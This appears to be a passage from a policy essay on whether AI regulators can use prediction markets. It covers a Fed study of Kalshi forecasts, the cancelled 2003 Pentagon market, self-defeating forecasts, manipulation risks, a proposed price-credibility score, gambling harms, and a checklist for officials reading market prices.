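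Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) calls the paper "a significant vote of confidence". The paper opens with a notice that it is preliminary and that its conclusions do not indicate that the Fed's Board agrees. DeFi Rate's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools* contrasts the paper with an analysis from CEPR, a network of economists, which suggests treating the prices as useful indicators rather than precise forecasts. The CEPR view fits the error figures better than the Axios headline does.

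An AI regulator that wanted to run a similar test would need recurring questions, official answers to them, and an existing forecast to beat. Monthly inflation figures provide all of this, but AI regulators would have to create most of it. They could ask the same questions every quarter, for example about employment in a dozen occupations, and pay a small panel to answer them too. Contracts on whether bookkeeping jobs will fall by 5%, 10% and 20% could distinguish a likely small decline from a possible collapse, which a single contract at 5% can't do.

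The study also suggests that a market can be useful even if its forecasts are no better than anyone else's. When two Fed governors gave speeches in the summer of 2025, the implied chance of a rate cut in July rose to 25%, then fell after a strong jobs report. The Fed could see within hours how traders had understood its officials. Similarly, a regulator that announced a deadline for safety tests could see whether traders expected it to enforce the deadline.

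### The market that never opened

In 2003 the US Defense Department was about to open a prediction market on the Middle East when political opposition ended the project in a day. Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, has published a history of the project, *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The history traces the market to a research programme at DARPA, the department's agency for high-risk research.

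Traders were to forecast political instability, military activity and economic growth in eight countries every quarter. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of a contract on how fast Egypt's non-oil economy would grow. Traders could also have bet on combinations of events, such as how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect oil prices and stability there.

The sums were tiny, with individual bets limited to a few tens of dollars. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days, so the team built an automated market maker and set aside $50,000 to subsidise it. The project had planned to give a hundred testers $100 each to start trading on 1 September.

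But the background of the project's website showed a faint sample trading screen, whose examples included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the market at a press conference. Newspapers called it "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque" (Meirowitz and Tucker 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). The Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Hanson complains that the senators falsely accused the project of planning bets on individual terrorist attacks. He says that nobody in Congress asked whether this was true or whether the team could remove the offensive parts, and that DARPA didn't defend the project.

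He is right that the examples misrepresented the project. But they were on its own website, and two months earlier DARPA had described the wider programme to Congress in terms of forecasting a biological attack on Israel, so it was natural for the senators to think the market would cover such events. In Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), Hanson himself blamed the "unfortunate examples used on the Web site".

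Better examples might not have satisfied Wyden, who had several objections. MSNBC (2003) quotes him as saying that trading "terrorism and atrocity futures" was "morally over the line", unlike trading corn. His office's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003) objects to an $8 million budget request and connects the market to a surveillance programme he was already trying to stop. The same DARPA office ran both, and Looney notes that the surveillance programme had put the agency on the front pages earlier that year.

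Press coverage became more favorable over time, according to a working paper by Hanson cited in Econlib (2005). Hanson was not a neutral judge, and the market was already gone by the time coverage improved.

Nobody ever traded in the market, so its cancellation isn't evidence of how accurate it would have been, but an AI regulator can still learn from how it ended. The agency should show its full list of contracts to legislators, including likely critics, before the public sees it, and have an official ready to answer questions on launch day. It should also run its own market separately from any surveillance or law enforcement. It should leave out contracts on attacks and deaths, which would invite the same kind of press conference.

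According to Hanson's history, the team had hoped to cover the whole world but needed an independent judge of how much instability each country had experienced. The Economist Intelligence Unit charged so much for this that the project could cover only one region. Questions about AI incidents would also need an independent judge, and a sponsor who spends everything on liquidity will be unable to pay for one.

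### When a warning prevents the event

A forecast that people act on can change the outcome. Suppose an AI incident has a 40% chance of happening this year if a regulator does nothing, and a 10% chance if it orders extra safety checks. The regulator promises to order them whenever the price of a contract on the incident is above 25 cents.

No price for the contract is consistent with how the regulator would respond to it. At 40 cents the regulator would act, so the contract would be worth only 10 cents, but at 10 cents the regulator would do nothing, so it would be worth 40.

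A vaguer policy allows a stable price. If traders think the regulator is equally likely to act or not, the contract is worth 25 cents. But the price doesn't show whether the danger is moderate, or serious but likely to be dealt with by the regulator. An official who concludes from it that no action is needed could remove the expected response that kept the price low.

Conditional markets could in principle separate these cases, though they have the selection problems already described. It is simpler for the regulator to watch something that its response won't quickly change, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack in a controlled test. The regulator should also record when it acted. If it ordered the checks when the price was 40 cents and no incident followed, the forecast should not be counted as a failure.

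Markets on the regulator's own decisions are circular in a similar way. They can show how traders understood the regulator's last statement, but if it used them to choose a policy, it would be following traders' guesses about what it was going to do.

People sometimes change an outcome because they have seen the bets on it. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that traders had bet he or his colleagues would say. Astral Codex Ten reports that he later called this trolling. It did no great harm, but an AI company's president could decide the outcome of some AGI contracts just as easily.

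Publicity also gives people a reason to distort the price. A laboratory facing a hearing on safety might bet heavily against an AI incident to make one look less likely, and treat its expected loss as an advertising cost. The distorted price is worth more to the laboratory when news programmes quote it more often. A broadcaster or regulator can make the distortion more expensive by using the average price over several weeks.

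### Testing the idea of prices as focal points

Nechepurenko argues that a prominent price can become a focal point, something people coordinate around because they expect others to do so. A donor who sees a candidate's odds collapse may stop giving, partly because she expects other donors to stop, and her decision then weakens the candidate. He thinks these effects are much stronger among donors, officials and journalists than among ordinary voters.

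The paper proposes a score for whether a price movement will influence people in this way:

credibility = persistence × (1 − two-sidedness) × (1 − concentration)

Persistence compares price changes over 30 minutes with those over five minutes. It is above 1 if movements tend to continue and below 1 if they tend to reverse. Two-sidedness is near 1 when buying and selling are balanced, and near 0 when nearly everyone trades in the same direction. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each trader's share of the total, so it is 1 if a single trader holds everything. The paper applies the score to Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory in 2024:

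| Event | Immediate change in price | Change after four hours | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's debate with Trump | +11.1 points | +2.0 | 0.15 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | +10.9 points | +10.9 | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 | 0.22 |

Giving less weight to a jump that vanishes within hours is reasonable, but the scores are weak evidence. Nechepurenko estimated them from other researchers' verbal descriptions of the trading. He had no figures for concentration, so he assumed the same value for all three events. He reports no data on what donors or journalists did afterwards and doesn't say how high a score must be before people respond, so the table can't show that the score predicts anyone's behaviour.

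The debate example also mixes up two contracts. The low score of 0.15 comes from the contract on a Trump victory. Democratic donors deciding whether to abandon Biden would have cared more about the contract on his withdrawal, which went from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% the next day. The paper uses the 0.15 to argue that the market gave a weak signal in Biden's case, but it gives no score for the withdrawal contract.

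The formula may also reward manipulation. According to the paper, one-sided trading can be a sign of manipulation in a thin market, yet it raises the score. The concentration term is supposed to correct for this. If one person did all the trading after a piece of news through one account, concentration would be 1 and the score would be zero. If he divided his trades equally among four accounts, the number that Théo, the French trader, had, measured concentration would fall to 0.25 and the last term would rise from zero to 0.75.

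The paper's best evidence comes from finance. In April 2024 a high inflation figure lowered the implied chance of a June interest-rate cut from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and traders and firms used the new probability in their decisions. But they had also seen the inflation figure, so even in this case nobody can say how much they responded to the price and how much to the news behind it. Nechepurenko acknowledges this and presents his causal claims as conditional.

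An experiment could separate the effect of seeing a market price from the effect of knowing that colleagues have seen it. Researchers could give a few hundred officials the same briefing on an AI risk, add the market price to half of the copies, and compare what the officials recommend. To test the effect of common knowledge, they could tell some of the officials who saw the price that all their colleagues had seen it too. If that made no difference, the case for a public price over a private forecast would be much weaker.

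### What the betting costs

Anyone who promotes prediction markets for their information also has to consider that most customers use them to gamble. The Week's *Gambling on everything* describes a 24-year-old engineer who put $10,000 into Kalshi in eight days and took out loans to keep betting. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, says the exchanges are "destroying the lives of families and countless Americans, especially young men". An anecdote and a politician's claim don't show how common serious losses are. But customers as a group lose money to fees, and the exchanges offer sports bets in states that ban sports betting.

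Little of this betting produces useful information. Kalshi and Polymarket handled about $12 billion in December 2025. By Schwarz's count, monthly trading on potentially useful questions in early 2026 was about 4% of that. The AI trading he counted was roughly $1 million a month, or less than 0.01% of the December total. His count may be too low, but even the $29 million bet on January's best AI model is only about 0.25% of $12 billion.

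One defence of sports markets is that they bring in customers who will later trade on serious questions. Schwarz takes this idea seriously because he used entertaining markets to attract users when he built Google's internal exchange. But it hasn't consistently worked on Kalshi and Polymarket. Alexander, who spent years promoting prediction markets, now writes about the gambling: "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad."

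Markets can be informative without a sports book attached. A separate exchange could run a sponsor's contracts on employment and wages, with a limit on each customer's losses. A low limit would discourage serious research, so the exchange could allow larger stakes for people who prove they can afford to lose them.

A sponsor who uses Kalshi or Polymarket gets an existing crowd of traders, but also helps make a betting site look respectable. News partnerships also add to that respectability. A broadcaster could reduce this effect by showing prices without links to open an account, and by quoting only markets that help explain the story.

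### When an official is shown an AI market price

1. Read the contract and write down, in one sentence, what has to happen for it to pay. Disregard the price if the decision depends on something else, such as AGI itself when the contract is about an announcement.
2. Write down the probability at which the decision would change. If the price is nowhere near it, and isn't likely to get there before the decision is due, the price doesn't matter.
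3. Ask how much it would cost to push the price across that line, and who would gain from doing so. If a company could gain more than it would spend, use the average price over the past month and don't act on it without other evidence.
4. Ask whether traders already expect the government to act. If they do, a low price is no reason to do nothing.
5. Get a forecast, with reasons, from someone who hasn't seen the price. If the two are far apart, find out why before making the decision.
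6. Record the exchange, the time, the best offers to buy and sell, and how much money stands behind them. Keep a copy of the contract's rules and the other forecast, and note what the government decided. Add the outcome when it is known.

An official should ignore the price if traders are arguing over what the rules mean, if almost nobody is offering to trade, or if the winnings would be worthless once the event happened. If the price has jumped without any public news, an insider or a manipulator may have moved it, and the official should ask the laboratory concerned what has happened before relying on the price.
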